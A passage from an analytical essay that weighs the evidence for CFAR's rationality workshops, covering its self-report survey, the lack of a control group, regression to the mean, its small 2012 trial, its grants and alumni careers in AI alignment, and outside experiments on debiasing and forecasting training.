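Nearly all the measures that improved were people's descriptions of themselves, and a workshop may teach participants which answers are the good ones. Keys thought this most likely for two measures, one about emotions and one about projects. The projects measure included a question on whether people think in advance about obstacles, which Murphyjitsu teaches them to do. That question had the largest effect of the four in its scale, 0.48. The two measures also have the largest effects in the whole study. The six established measures that improved have an average effect of 0.17, and the other seven have an average of 0.32. CFAR may have asked about the things it taught, in which case real gains would also be largest there. The survey can't separate the two explanations.

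CFAR also surveyed two friends of each participant, before the workshop and again about a year later, which was a good way to check the participants' own answers. A friend who has never heard of Murphyjitsu has little reason to think that planning for obstacles is the right answer, and may well have noticed whether the participant had started doing it. In December 2015 CFAR had almost finished collecting this data and promised to report it, but the results do not seem to have been published.

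People who gained nothing may also have been less willing to fill in a half-hour survey for CFAR. If the 61 who didn't reply had not changed at all, every effect would shrink to 69 per cent of its reported size, and the effect on conscientiousness, for example, would fall from 0.24 to 0.17. Keys thought this too pessimistic for two reasons, both based on an overall score that combined the measures that had improved. The 135 respondents gained 0.54 on this score, measured in standard deviations of the changes and not of the original scores, so the figure isn't comparable with the effects in the table. First, the quickest tenth to reply had improved the most, but among the rest, people who needed several reminders had improved almost as much as those who didn't. Extending the trend to the people who never replied gave 0.51. Second, he pressed the stragglers from the last two workshops until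 88 per cent had replied, and their average was again 0.54. Missing replies are probably the least serious of the study's problems.

The lack of a control group, a set of similar people who did not attend, is much more serious. GiveWell, which evaluates charities, warns that simple before-and-after comparisons may count unrelated changes as effects of a programme. In any year, some people in their twenties will get better jobs or meet a partner. Keys pointed to research showing that happiness and emotional stability don't rise on average over people's twenties, and that conscientiousness rises by only about 0.03 a year. But people who pay $3,900 for four days of self-improvement aren't average, and they are probably trying other things as well. Keys also checked whether such people were steadily improving anyway. If they were, older participants should have started with better scores, and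 those who took the second survey after 15 months should have gained more than those who took it after six. Neither was true overall, although older participants did start slightly higher on conscientiousness, self-efficacy and the quality of their working hours.

Readers still sometimes treat the study as though it had a control group. *My experience of the 2025 CFAR Workshop* calls CFAR's results impressive, comparing the gains in satisfaction with work to the effect of antidepressants, typically about 0.3. But the 0.3 is the difference between patients who took the drug and patients who took a placebo, many of whom also get better. CFAR's 0.36 is the whole change over a year, including any that would have happened without the workshop. The writer agreed when a commenter pointed this out.

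### Regression to the mean

People may be more likely to sign up for a workshop when life is going badly. If so, many would feel better a year later without any help, because unusually bad periods tend to end. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

Suppose entrants start 0.5 standard deviations below the average for people like them, and the correlation between scores a year apart is 0.7. On average, people then keep 70 per cent of their distance from the average, so after a year the entrants will be 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 standard deviations below it. They will have gained 0.15 standard deviations even if the workshop had no effect, which is about as much as the study found for self-efficacy, romantic satisfaction and emotional stability.

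Some measures are more stable than others, and the published figures allow a rough estimate of the correlation between each measure's scores in the two surveys. If scores were equally spread out in both surveys, this correlation r satisfies 2(1 − r) = n(d/t)², where n is the number of people, d the effect size and t the test statistic. For conscientiousness, 2(1 − r) = 129 × (0.24/4.38)² = 0.39, so r is about 0.81. The table gives the same calculation for four other measures, again assuming that entrants started 0.5 below average.

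| Measure | Estimated correlation | Gain with no effect at all | Gain in the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional stability | 0.85 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.81 | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| Happiness | 0.76 | 0.12 | 0.19 |
| Satisfaction with work | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| Feeling less stuck | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.31 |

On these assumptions, regression to the mean would account for the whole change in feeling stuck and three-quarters of the gain in satisfaction with work, but less than half of the gain in conscientiousness. The correlations are only estimates, and they would also be low if the workshop had helped some people much more than others. The gain in conscientiousness still looks like the study's best result. It was measured on an established scale, its confidence interval is well above zero, and neither ageing nor regression easily explains it. But it is based on how people described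 themselves about a year after a workshop that taught them ways to follow through on their plans.

Nobody knows whether participants started low. Keys asked his colleagues, without telling them why, whether people tended to arrive at a low point or a high point, on a scale from −10 (low) to 10 (high). Five replied, with −4, −2, 2, 3 and 3. The average is slightly high, which would mean that regression to the mean made the workshop look a little worse than it was, but all five stressed that they were guessing. Many participants had signed up months ahead, so some of the rebound may have happened before they took the first survey. CFAR could have found out by surveying people twice before the workshop, once when they applied and again just before they came.

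### The randomised trial of 2012

In the summer of 2012, CFAR admitted some applicants to its minicamps at random. Fifteen got a place, and 17 served as controls. Both groups answered surveys beforehand and about a year later, and CFAR also asked their friends to rate them. At the end of 2013, CFAR told donors that income, happiness and exercise had not visibly risen. It reported significant gains on two short questionnaires, one on emotional stability (p = 0.002) and one on self-efficacy (p = 0.007), but a much larger number of negative results.

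A trial of 32 people has an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of about one standard deviation, but less than a 10 per cent chance of detecting one of 0.2. The lack of a rise in income or happiness is therefore very weak evidence that the workshop had no effect on them. The positive results are also hard to interpret, because in groups this small a difference must be about 0.7 standard deviations to be significant, so significant effects are likely to be overestimates. Keys made the same point about small samples with many outcomes. When he measured the two traits again in the longer study, they had risen by 0.13 and 0.16. This mildly supports the trial's result but can't confirm it, because the longer study had no control group.

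Some readers wondered why CFAR had measured income and happiness if it didn't expect them to rise. Its staff replied that they had known the trial was too small to settle much, and had asked many questions to see which were worth testing properly later. That is a sensible use of a pilot if a larger trial follows. CFAR said in 2013 that it would run another trial soon if it had the money, and later suggested 2015, but it seems never to have run a second trial of admissions.

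In the comments on CFAR's 2013 appeal to donors, *Why CFAR?*, one reader saw no clear evidence that the workshops had made people more capable, altruistic and clear-thinking. He valued them more as a way to develop and test training than for what they then taught. That is a good reason to fund CFAR only if it does the testing and publishes the results. It did publish one negative result in *Surprise as a Cue to Probability*, the first of a series of online experiments that it promised to report whether or not the results were exciting. CFAR asked 101 people to estimate the probability of facts about Americans, such as whether a young conservative has a tattoo. Some first had to imagine meeting such a person and say how surprised they would be by the tattoo, a task close to the surprise test in Murphyjitsu. This didn't make their estimates more accurate, and it raised the average estimate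 on all 13 questions, perhaps because imagining something makes it seem more likely. CFAR noted that the method might still work with more instruction, or on questions about people's own plans.

In 2015, a member of the control group in CFAR's 2012 trial complained on LessWrong that CFAR had never reported the data. The staff admitted that this was a mistake, said they had thought the trial too small to be informative, and promised to write it up. CFAR does not seem to have published the full results.

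### How big a trial would need to be

Most of the gains on established scales were below 0.2, so a useful trial should be able to detect an effect of that size. The usual standard is an 80 per cent chance of finding the effect at the 5 per cent significance level. The number of people needed in each group is then

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.2² = 392,

where 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the 80 per cent. The trial would need about 780 people in all. If only 69 per cent answered the second survey, it would have to start with about 570 in each group. At 30 people per workshop that is 19 workshops, more than the 16 that CFAR ran in 2013 and 2014 together. The 2012 trial had about one twenty-fifth of the 780. CFAR had 909 alumni by July 2017, but it had no comparable group of people who had wanted to come and had agreed to wait.

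A trial needs fewer people if it adjusts for their earlier scores. The number needed is then multiplied by 1 − r², where r is again the correlation between the two surveys. For conscientiousness this comes to about 140 per group, or 200 allowing for people who don't reply. CFAR's study had 196 participants, about enough for one group in a decent trial of that measure, but it lacked another 200 applicants who would wait a year. For satisfaction with work, which is much less stable, it would have needed about 310 per group before allowing for missing replies.

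Keys explained that CFAR had decided against a control group because it would be expensive to find people who wanted to attend and then keep them away for a year. A shorter wait is cheaper, and *A local community course that raises mental wellbeing* describes a trial in which the control group took the course eight weeks later. But the researchers could compare the groups for only two months, because the controls then started the course.

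CFAR could also have used a comparison group without randomising. It considered LessWrong readers, people on its mailing list and applicants it had turned down, but decided against using them in this study. People who had been accepted but couldn't attend would have made an even better comparison, though CFAR thought there were too few of them. A non-randomised group would have shown whether people interested in CFAR improve over a year anyway, although it could still have differed from the attendees in other ways. It would also have needed to be large enough to detect an effect. *Case control survey of EAGx attendees*, a study of people who went to effective altruism conferences, had a comparison group and found no change in behaviour, but commenters objected that it was too small to detect a difference of about 0.2.

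None of these measures assessed the quality of anyone's research. If Ruth, the researcher with the stalled project, became happier, more conscientious and better at planning, she would score higher on most of the survey, even if she spent the year on a tool that could never work. CFAR's staff later described the standard psychological scales as a rough check that the workshop was doing something. They said the scales were little help in improving the classes, partly because one workshop has too few people to tell a real change from noise. CFAR also counted alumni who had moved into more useful careers, but that doesn't measure how well they think about their work.

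CFAR came closest to measuring thinking directly in the 2012 trial. Before the minicamps, it interviewed applicants about intellectual topics and scored their answers for epistemic rationality. The scores were unreliable and took a lot of work to produce, so CFAR didn't interview people again afterwards and dropped the interviews from its later surveys.

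## Careers, hiring and funders' assessments

Open Philanthropy, CFAR's largest funder, gives away money for the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna. In July 2016 it granted CFAR $1,035,000 over two years. Open Philanthropy's staff wrote that they were interested in the workshops mainly as a way to introduce people to the effective altruism community or strengthen their ties to it. They hoped that some participants would change their career plans, for instance to work on the risks of advanced AI. They cited no test of whether the workshops improved anyone's reasoning, and their sources didn't include Keys's survey, which CFAR had published the year before.

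### The grant of 2016

Little of Open Philanthropy's grant was for teaching. About 70 per cent ($720,000) was for improving how CFAR was run. This would pay for higher salaries, an executive assistant, an operations manager and outside accountants, and would free senior staff from selling workshop places. Another $100,000 was for scholarships, $120,000 for a European pilot of the summer school for gifted teenagers, and $95,000 for half the salary of a new employee. Open Philanthropy thought CFAR's management was below its usual standard and had improved little in two years, except perhaps in running the MIRI Summer Fellows Program. It made the grant anyway because it shared CFAR's goals and wanted more people to enter the fields it cared about.

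Open Philanthropy's staff described three cases in which CFAR had plausibly made a difference. Conversations with CFAR and comments by the physicist Max Tegmark suggested that the workshops had played a significant part in the founding of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks. The founder of Wave, a company that reduces the fees for sending money abroad, said CFAR had been influential in the company's success. The 2015 summer programme appeared to have recruited researchers for MIRI. Founders are well placed to know what influenced them, but not what they would have done without the workshop. The hires at MIRI are easier to check, but Open Philanthropy didn't say how many there were.

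When the funder made the grant, it found the value of helping MIRI recruit hard to judge, but guessed that it might be high. By the time it published its reasoning, it had evaluated MIRI and put the value substantially lower, though it was still quite unsure. Its estimate fell even though the summer programme's recruits were the same. A programme that only supplies researchers to one organisation is worth only as much as their research there, whereas people who have learned to think better should be more useful wherever they work.

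In deciding whether to renew the grant, Open Philanthropy also wanted CFAR to publish figures on its impact, especially on alumni who had significantly changed their career plans. It would ask whether scholarship holders would have come without the money, whether the summer programme had led to new hires at MIRI, and whether other groups working on AI risk had found staff or donors through CFAR. It hoped to see alumni in important jobs who gave CFAR some credit for their decisions or success. It worried that CFAR might mostly attract people with no background in AI or machine learning.

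All this makes sense for a funder who thinks too few people work on AI risk. But five months later Salamon argued that the field needed good thinking more than it needed supporters, and she later came to believe that recruiting had distorted the curriculum. Open Philanthropy was mostly betting on the last of her four premises, that people who attend go on to work on alignment, so its grant is almost no evidence for the other three.

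### Later grants

Rice and Naik's *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality* gives the dates and amounts of the main grants up to 2020.

| Date | Funder | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2015 | Future of Life Institute | $111,757 | A workshop for 45 promising AI students |
| May 2016 | Open Philanthropy | $304,000 | SPARC, the American summer school, for two years |
| July 2016 | Open Philanthropy | $1,035,000 | General support and the European pilot, for two years |
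| May 2017 | Open Philanthropy | $340,000 | The European summer school |
| January 2018 | Open Philanthropy | $560,000 | SPARC and related activities |
| January 2018 | Open Philanthropy | $1,000,000 | General support for two years |
| April 2019 | Long-Term Future Fund | $150,000 | Covering a shortfall |
| August 2019 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $110,000 | Not specified |
| November 2019 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $150,000 | Not specified |
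| February 2020 | Open Philanthropy | $375,000 | Exit grant, enough for about a year |

Open Philanthropy granted about $3.6 million in total, more than a third of it for the summer schools, although Salamon preferred to teach adults. It asked whether the European pilot had attracted good students, whether they had enjoyed it, and whether the instructors thought it had gone well. A camp could do well on all three by choosing clever teenagers and giving them an enjoyable two weeks, even if it didn't improve their thinking.

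Open Philanthropy renewed its grant to CFAR in January 2018, a month after CFAR published an impact report. Open Philanthropy had said it would probably renew if CFAR met its milestones, which included better accounts and regular updates for supporters, and might also renew if CFAR achieved something unexpected. An exit grant is a last payment that gives an organisation time to find other funding. Funders leave for many reasons, including new priorities and doubts about management, so the exit, like the renewal, is weak evidence of the quality of the classes.

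In April 2019 the Long-Term Future Fund, which pools money from donors in the effective altruism movement, granted CFAR $150,000 to help it get through the next few months without major cuts. Oliver Habryka, who investigated the grant, explained that CFAR had held no fundraiser in 2018 after that year's harassment case. In August 2019 the fund recommended a similar grant, but withdrew the recommendation when a private donor offered to pay instead.

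According to the EA Forum's *Center for Applied Rationality* entry, the Survival and Flourishing Fund had given CFAR more than $1.6 million by June 2022. Only $260,000 of that appears in the 2019 grants, so most of it must have come in 2020 or later, when CFAR was running few workshops or none. The total is therefore a poor guide to what the fund thought of the workshops.

Small donors gave less over time. CFAR's winter fundraiser in 2017 raised $759,829, slightly more than its target. Two years later it raised $225,552, which was above a much lower target of $200,000 but far below its best-case goal of $650,000. Donors may have lost faith in the training, disliked how CFAR had handled the harassment case, or had other things to support.

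Few of these funders were outsiders. The Future of Life Institute paid for a CFAR workshop in 2015, and Open Philanthropy, which also supported the institute, later counted the institute's founding among CFAR's successes. People who know each other well can judge each other's character and competence better than a stranger could. But they probably share the same ideas about good thinking, and if those ideas are wrong, none of them is likely to notice.

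### What CFAR published about its alumni

In January 2017 CFAR published case studies of its effect on existential risk, covering MIRI, the Future of Life Institute and Arbital, an online discussion platform. Case studies can show how a workshop might matter, for example by bringing together two people who then start an organisation, but not how often this happens, because CFAR chose them after seeing which alumni had done something notable. If one per cent of CFAR's 909 alumni would have done something notable for AI safety anyway, CFAR would have about nine successes to write about even if its workshops had no effect. The MIRI case is even harder to interpret because MIRI and CFAR were so closely tied.

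A member of the team that runs LessWrong once guessed that more than 30 per cent of the people responsible for the recent growth of work on AI risk would say that reading Yudkowsky's essays or going to CFAR had been drastically important. If he is right, the essays and CFAR together had a large influence. But the essays are free and many people read them without ever attending a workshop, so CFAR's share could be anything from most of the 30 per cent to hardly any. He also agreed with a critic that work on rationality itself had made little progress.

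### Selection, connection and improvement

Alumni may end up working on alignment for several reasons. The programme may have picked people who were going to do it anyway (selection). It may have introduced them to an employer, given them friends in the field, or persuaded them that AI is dangerous (connection). Or it may have taught them to think better, so that they chose a better career or became good enough for an employer to want them (improvement). Only improvement would support Salamon's argument.

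Suppose 100 people attend a programme and 20 of them work on alignment five years later, compared with 12 of 100 applicants who narrowly missed a place. The applicants' outcomes are a good guess at what the attendees would have done anyway, so selection accounts for 12 of the 20 and the programme for eight. Now suppose 100 similar people spent the same days in the same house with the same researchers and employers, but had no classes, and 18 of them went into alignment. Then time with those researchers and employers accounts for six of the eight and the classes for two.

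A study needs about 330 people in each group to have the usual 80 per cent chance of telling 20 per cent from 12 per cent. CFAR might have managed that over several years, if it kept its records of rejected applicants. Telling 20 per cent from 18 per cent takes about 6,000 people in each group, more than six times the number of alumni CFAR had in 2017. Even with excellent records of who went where, a study would be unlikely to detect the effect of the classes.

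Counting careers also misses the improvement that matters most for research. If a workshop helps Ruth, the researcher with the stalled tool, to drop a doomed project three months sooner, the count doesn't change, because she already works on alignment. The count does rise if an exercise leads a sceptical engineer to join the field out of a fear of AI that he hasn't thought through.

Other records would be more useful, and some are cheap to keep:

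| Record | What it could show |
|---|---|
| Number of alumni working on alignment | Selection, connection and improvement added together |
| Career plans on the application form, compared with jobs five years later | How many were heading for the field already |
| Careers of applicants who narrowly missed a place | Selection |
| Who introduced each recruit to the employer, and when | Connection |
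| Ratings of alumni's research and that of similar colleagues, by judges who don't know who attended | Improvement, if the colleagues really are similar |
| Work by people who already had research jobs, before and after a workshop | Improvement, with recruitment out of the way |

CFAR had a chance to test whether its teaching changed researchers' work when it ran a workshop for MIRI's own researchers in November 2017. They already had the jobs and believed in the cause, so neither selection nor recruitment could explain any change in their work. The group would have been small, and research output varies a great deal from year to year. Even so, a few experienced judges could have compared proposals the researchers wrote before and after the workshop, without knowing which were which. That would have been better evidence about the teaching than any list of hires.

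Selection is still useful to an employer. At the workshops for computer scientists, MIRI's staff could watch how possible recruits dealt with hard questions and took criticism for days, rather than the hour or two of an ordinary interview. If this helped MIRI find good researchers it would have overlooked, it justified some of the workshops' cost even if nobody learned anything. For selection alone, though, MIRI could have given participants real research problems and skipped the classes on habits and planning.

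### Do trained rationalists achieve more?

If training makes people think much better, it ought to show in what they achieve. Scott Alexander, a blogger and psychiatrist, looked for such an advantage in his April 2009 post *Extreme Rationality: It's Not That Great*, three years before CFAR got its name. By extreme rationality he meant techniques from LessWrong and similar places that go beyond the reasoning of an intelligent person who knows some science. He saw almost no evidence that these techniques helped people to gain money or status or make scientific discoveries, though he didn't doubt that they made his own mind clearer or that ordinary good sense has huge benefits.

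Some of Alexander's evidence came from LessWrong, where a member had asked readers to list the good effects of rationality on their lives. Only a handful answered, and most gave no practical examples. Salamon, who gave one of the few impressive lists, was surprised that there weren't more, because placebo effects and coincidence alone should have produced them. Alexander also pointed out that Alfred Korzybski, who founded a movement called general semantics to improve how people think, had many followers but no unusual number of geniuses among them. Isaac Newton, he added, knew no formal theory of rationality and held some very strange beliefs.

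Alexander gave several reasons why clear thinking might not lead to success. People may lack the willpower to carry out better decisions. Most already think carefully about their own business and are irrational mainly about politics, religion and philosophy. Many skills work below the level of conscious thought; for example, studying calculus doesn't make anyone better at pool. Success also depends on so many other things, including height and hairstyle, that the effect of one more advantage is hard to see. He guessed that the correlation between extreme rationality and success was about 0.1, or perhaps 0.2 in fields such as finance.

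He also noticed a selection problem. He could think of successful people who had become interested in rationality, but of nobody who had started out only above average and become successful because of it. He wrote that Yudkowsky had been impressive before taking up the subject.

If rationality and success have a correlation of only 0.1, someone looking for successful rationalists would not notice a benefit from training. Suppose the correlation is causal and CFAR raised the rationality of all 909 alumni by one standard deviation. Their success would rise by 0.1 standard deviations, which would move an average person to about the 54th percentile. If the alumni were otherwise ordinary people, the expected number among the most successful one in a thousand would rise from about 0.9 to 1.3. If training had raised success by a full standard deviation, the number would be about 17, and people would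 have noticed. Alexander's evidence therefore counts against a large effect, and he did not claim more than that.

One commenter replied with a list of everyday mistakes that training should prevent, such as trying to persuade people by explaining what you want instead of what they would get out of it. Another answered that a reminder would work as well, and asked who would avoid those mistakes more often, someone who had read only that list or someone who had read everything else on the site, which would take at least 256 times as long. A third suggested that learning the pattern behind the mistakes might be better than memorising each one. Whether people can learn such a pattern and apply it to new cases is again the problem of far transfer, which debate can't settle.

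Several people thought Alexander was looking in the wrong place. One described a world in which the only way to become very rich is to win a lottery whose tickets cost more than they are worth on average. Everyone very rich in that world is irrational, but rational people do better on average. Funders who look for outstanding alumni could make the same mistake, since the most spectacular careers often come from long shots. Another commenter said that rationality is mainly the art of not failing. A list of achievements would miss that benefit because it leaves out the failures people avoided, such as joining a cult.

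The argument that rationalists weren't winning kept recurring. A LessWrong user, sailor vulcan, agreed with it and thought the site's members would have been successful if LessWrong had first attracted competent business people instead of scientists and *Harry Potter* fans. He may be right, but those people would probably have been successful without the site. A reader who had expected large improvements in every area of life wrote *Why Aren’t Rationalists Winning (Again)*.

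Defenders replied with examples, including books, startups and fortunes made in Bitcoin. One of them called Sam Bankman-Fried perhaps the biggest example of a financially successful rationalist. Bankman-Fried ran a cryptocurrency trading company, and a jury convicted him of fraud in 2023.

More systematic comparisons have the same problem with selection. In *Rationalists Are Probably Less Kinky*, the writer Aella reported on more than 2,000 people who had taken a "how rationalist are you" survey on her website. The high scorers seemed to have noticeably better lives. But the questions that counted most towards the score were about liking LessWrong and similar sites, so it didn't measure training. The high scorers also did better on a set of reasoning puzzles, averaging 107 against 95 for the others on a scale with a median of 100. That difference could explain some of why their lives were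 better, and a workshop that attracted such people would have impressive alumni even if its training had no effect. Aella warned that her respondents were far from typical and treated the results as clues.

Alexander's doubts about money and status may not apply to alignment. He thought people reason well where their own interests are at stake and badly about politics, religion and philosophy. Speculation about superintelligence is closer to philosophy than to running a shop, so by his account training might help there even if it doesn't make people richer. Another writer, who doubted that LessWrong's members were especially good at winning in general, made a similar exception for fields in which accurate beliefs matter most. Newton is still some evidence against this view, since he did exceptionally well on questions of that kind without the training. But he could check his theory against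 the motion of the planets, and alignment researchers mostly lack that kind of feedback.

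## Controlled experiments on training people to reason better

CFAR's randomised trial had only 32 participants, but psychologists elsewhere have run much larger experiments on whether people can learn to reason better. Although these experiments didn't test CFAR's workshops, they bear on two of Salamon's premises, that teaching can improve the kind of thinking alignment needs and that a workshop of a few days is long enough. Several used less than two hours of training, so if that training worked, four days should be plenty. But people usually improve most on tasks like the ones they practised, so how much the test differed from the training matters as much as the size of the gain.

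### Tests of the same biases

The largest gains came on tests that closely resembled the training. In *Debiasing Decisions* (2015), Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues tried to reduce six biases that their sponsor, the American intelligence research agency IARPA, considered a problem for analysts. These included confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes; anchoring, relying too much on the first number one sees; and the bias blind spot, thinking oneself less biased than other people.

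The researchers ran two experiments in Pittsburgh, each covering three of the biases. Participants first answered questions designed to provoke the biases. The researchers then randomly assigned them to watch a 30-minute video or play a detective game that took about an hour. The video defined each bias, showed actors committing it and suggested remedies. The game required players to make decisions that tempted them into the biases, then showed them how biased their choices had been and gave them practice questions. Everyone answered a new set of questions immediately afterwards, and about 80 per cent answered another set online, eight weeks later in the first experiment and twelve weeks later in the second.

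| Experiment | Training | People trained | Reduction in bias straight afterwards | Reduction 8 or 12 weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Game | 160 | 1.68 | 1.11 |
| First | Video | 83 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Second | Game | 156 | 1.74 | 1.16 |
| Second | Video | 82 | 1.75 | 1.07 |

These effect sizes are very large, partly because of how the researchers calculated them. Judging by their test statistics, they divided the average change by the spread of people's changes, as Keys did for his overall score, which usually gives a bigger number. Players' bias scores were 35 per cent lower after eight weeks in the first experiment and 24 per cent lower after twelve weeks in the second.

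There was also some sign of transfer. The first experiment tested six forms of confirmation bias, of which the game taught only three. Two months later, players had, oddly, improved more on the three untaught forms (by 0.65) than on the three taught ones (by 0.24). They may have learned something general, or they may have improved just from having answered such questions before. Without an untrained group, the researchers couldn't tell which. Random assignment supports only the comparison between the game and the video. The game was clearly better in the first experiment, but in the second its advantage was narrow, if it had one (p = 0.057 after three months).

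In both experiments, the video was better than the game at teaching people to recognise the biases and tell them apart. In the first, viewers scored 69 out of 100 on this straight after training and players scored 59, but the players later gave less biased answers. Someone who has read a great deal about biases on LessWrong may, like the viewers, be good at recognising biases but less good at avoiding them. Classes in which people work through problems together could do better. Yoon, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2021) found that people improved more by watching someone else make the decisions than by practising themselves.

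### A new decision

A common objection to these results is that people watch for bias only when they know they are being tested for it. Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge tested this in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* (2019). A business school in Paris offered its graduate students a free session of the detective game, on a choice of dates. During the same few weeks, a teacher gave them a case about motor racing in an ordinary class, without telling them it was connected to the game.

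The case is based on the 1986 launch of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart after taking off in cold weather. The student runs a racing team and must choose between racing, at the risk of an expensive engine failure, and withdrawing, at a large but certain cost. One graph shows the temperatures at which engines failed, with no obvious pattern, and a second shows the temperatures at which they didn't fail. Comparing the two shows that the engine will almost certainly fail on a day as cold as this one, but a student who already wants to race has little reason to look at the second graph.

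Of the 108 students who hadn't yet played the game, 72.2 per cent chose to race, the worse option, compared with 58.8 per cent of the 182 who had. The training seems to have changed the decision of about one student in seven, although most of the trained students still chose wrongly. The effect size is about 0.33, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 0.05 to 0.61. *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* originally reported in its abstract that trained students were 29 per cent less likely to choose the worse option. The abstract on the publisher's website now gives 19 per cent, which matches the figures in the paper.

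The same students also allow a comparison between trained and untrained people, which the 2015 experiments lacked. After the case, 225 of them took tests of two other biases covered by the game, the bias blind spot and the tendency to explain behaviour by character instead of circumstances. Trained students were less biased than untrained ones by 0.50 and 0.63 standard deviations. So the earlier gains probably didn't come just from taking a similar test twice.

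The students weren't assigned at random, however. They chose their own dates, and more thoughtful students may have signed up for earlier ones. The trained group did better on three trick questions that reward people for checking their first answer (2.44 right against 2.18), though the game might have caused that too. The effect remained when the researchers adjusted for grades and for the trick questions. They also compared just the 94 students who had played within three days of the case, before or after, and who were probably more alike. Of these, 48 per cent of the trained students raced, compared with 73 per cent of the others. This is reassuring, but the researchers had not registered their analysis in advance, and 94 people is a small sample.

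A harder problem is that the study used only one case, in which the cautious choice was right. Training made students less confident in their decisions. If it made them more cautious in general, they would do better on this case but worse on one where the bold choice was right. The researchers still found an effect after adjusting for confidence, but it was barely statistically significant (p = 0.047). Adding a second case where the bold choice was right would have been a much better check.

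The students' written reasons give some idea of what had changed. Trained students gave fewer arguments for racing (an average of 1.45 versus 2.07), but not significantly more arguments against it (1.23 versus 1.08). They found racing less attractive, but were hardly any better at finding the evidence that ruled it out. Ruth, the researcher with the stalled tool, needs both skills, because even if she stops collecting reasons to believe in her tool, she still has to think of the test that would show it doesn't work.

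The effect may last for a while. Students who had played at least 43 days before the case did about as well as those who had played within eleven days of it. In PsyPost's *Rewiring decision making* (2024), the three researchers noted that this was a single field experiment and that others needed to replicate it.

### Forecasts of world events

The best evidence that training can improve judgement about difficult real-world questions comes from forecasting. In 2011, IARPA started a tournament in which five university teams competed to predict world events. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) covers the first two years of the winning team, the Good Judgment Project. Its members forecast 199 events, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012, and could change their forecasts until each question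 closed. They all had a university degree, and nearly two-thirds had some postgraduate training, so they were probably more like CFAR's participants than the general public is.

The researchers randomly assigned people to receive training or not, and to work alone or in teams. The main training took about 45 minutes. It taught people to start by asking how often an event had happened in a set of similar past cases, called a reference class. Kahneman's colleague did this when he remembered how long other textbook teams had taken. Trainees also learned to average several estimates and to watch for overconfidence.

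The tournament used the original Brier score, which for a yes-or-no question is twice the squared error, so scores run from 0 (best) to 2 (worst). The table shows average scores in the second year for questions that stayed open for at least a month.

| Forecasters | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
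| In teams, untrained | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| In teams, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters (the previous year's best, in teams) | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

A forecaster who always gave 56 per cent to the outcome that occurred would score 0.39, and one who always gave it 58 per cent would score about 0.36. Among people working alone, training therefore raised the probability given to the correct answer by about two percentage points midway through a question's life. Working in a team raised it by about four, and the superforecasters gave the correct answer a probability of about 69 per cent.

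The gain of two percentage points looks much larger when compared with the spread among forecasters, which is small because most of their error comes from how hard the questions are. People with probability training beat the untrained in each of the tournament's four years, by 10, 12, 6 and 7 per cent, or about 0.5, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.3 standard deviations of individual forecasters' accuracy. These are good results for training that never took more than an hour and had to last through a forecasting season of eight to ten months.

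One weakness is that these figures include only people who answered more than 30 questions. In the first year, 152 untrained people working alone did so, compared with only 119 with probability training, although the groups started out at roughly the same size. If the worst forecasters in the trained group gave up, training would look better than it was. But in the second year, when the effect was largest, almost nobody dropped out of either group, so dropout can't explain much of the effect.

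It is less clear which part of the training helped. In the fourth year, trained forecasters could tick boxes to show which principles they had used to explain a forecast. Forecasts that relied on a reference class were more accurate than others, while those that relied on the training's political science were not. But the forecasters chose when to use each principle, and they may have used reference classes on questions where good ones were easy to find.

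Selecting the best forecasters did more than training. After the first year, the project put its top 2 per cent, 60 people, in five teams of twelve. Mellers and colleagues (2015), in *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions*, described this as the winning strategy. These superforecasters made an average of 7.8 predictions per question, compared with 1.6 for members of ordinary teams. They may have done well because they were talented, worked with other talented people, or worked much harder. None of the top performers worked alone, so nobody can say how much each of these mattered.

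Ability also mattered in the rest of the sample. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015), which covers 743 of the project's forecasters, lists cognitive ability, political knowledge, open-mindedness, training and teamwork among the predictors of accuracy. Training didn't reliably help the cleverest people more than the others, which is relevant to CFAR because it mostly teaches clever people.

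Good methods can still lead to a bad forecast on a single question. One question asked whether a clash in the South or East China Sea would kill a civilian by the end of 2011. The best forecasters started at about 20 per cent, based on how often such incidents had happened before, and lowered the figure over the following months. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored an average of 1.44 on this question, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone. It takes dozens of questions to show that the trained teams were better forecasters.

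These results are the strongest support for what Salamon called Brier boosting. But 45 minutes of online training takes far less time and money than a four-day workshop in a shared house, so a workshop would have to do something more to be worth the difference. It might get people to apply the methods to their own decisions, but the tournament didn't measure that.

### Critical thinking, working memory and schooling

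Teachers have long tried to improve students' reasoning in general, not just on a particular task. *Strategies for Teaching Students to Think Critically* (Abrami, Bernard and colleagues, 2015) pooled 341 effects from studies that compared students who had received such teaching with students who hadn't. The average effect on standardised tests of critical thinking was 0.30. Discussion, realistic problems and mentoring all helped, and CFAR's workshops had something like all three. The effects varied a lot in an earlier stage of the same project, *Instructional Interventions Affecting Critical Thinking Skills and Dispositions*, which covered 161 effects with an average of 0.34 and a standard deviation of 0.61. If those effects followed a bell curve, more than a quarter were below zero, though some of that is chance.

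The project also shows how much a study's design affects its results. Clearing House Unterricht's *Critical Thinking as an Instructional Goal* (2023), a German university's summary of the research for teachers, gives the average effects from an early stage of the analysis, before Abrami and colleagues dropped the weaker studies:

| Design | Average effect | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after, with no comparison group | 0.39 | 363 |
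| Comparison group, not assigned at random | 0.33 | 361 |
| Comparison group, assigned at random | 0.30 | 128 |

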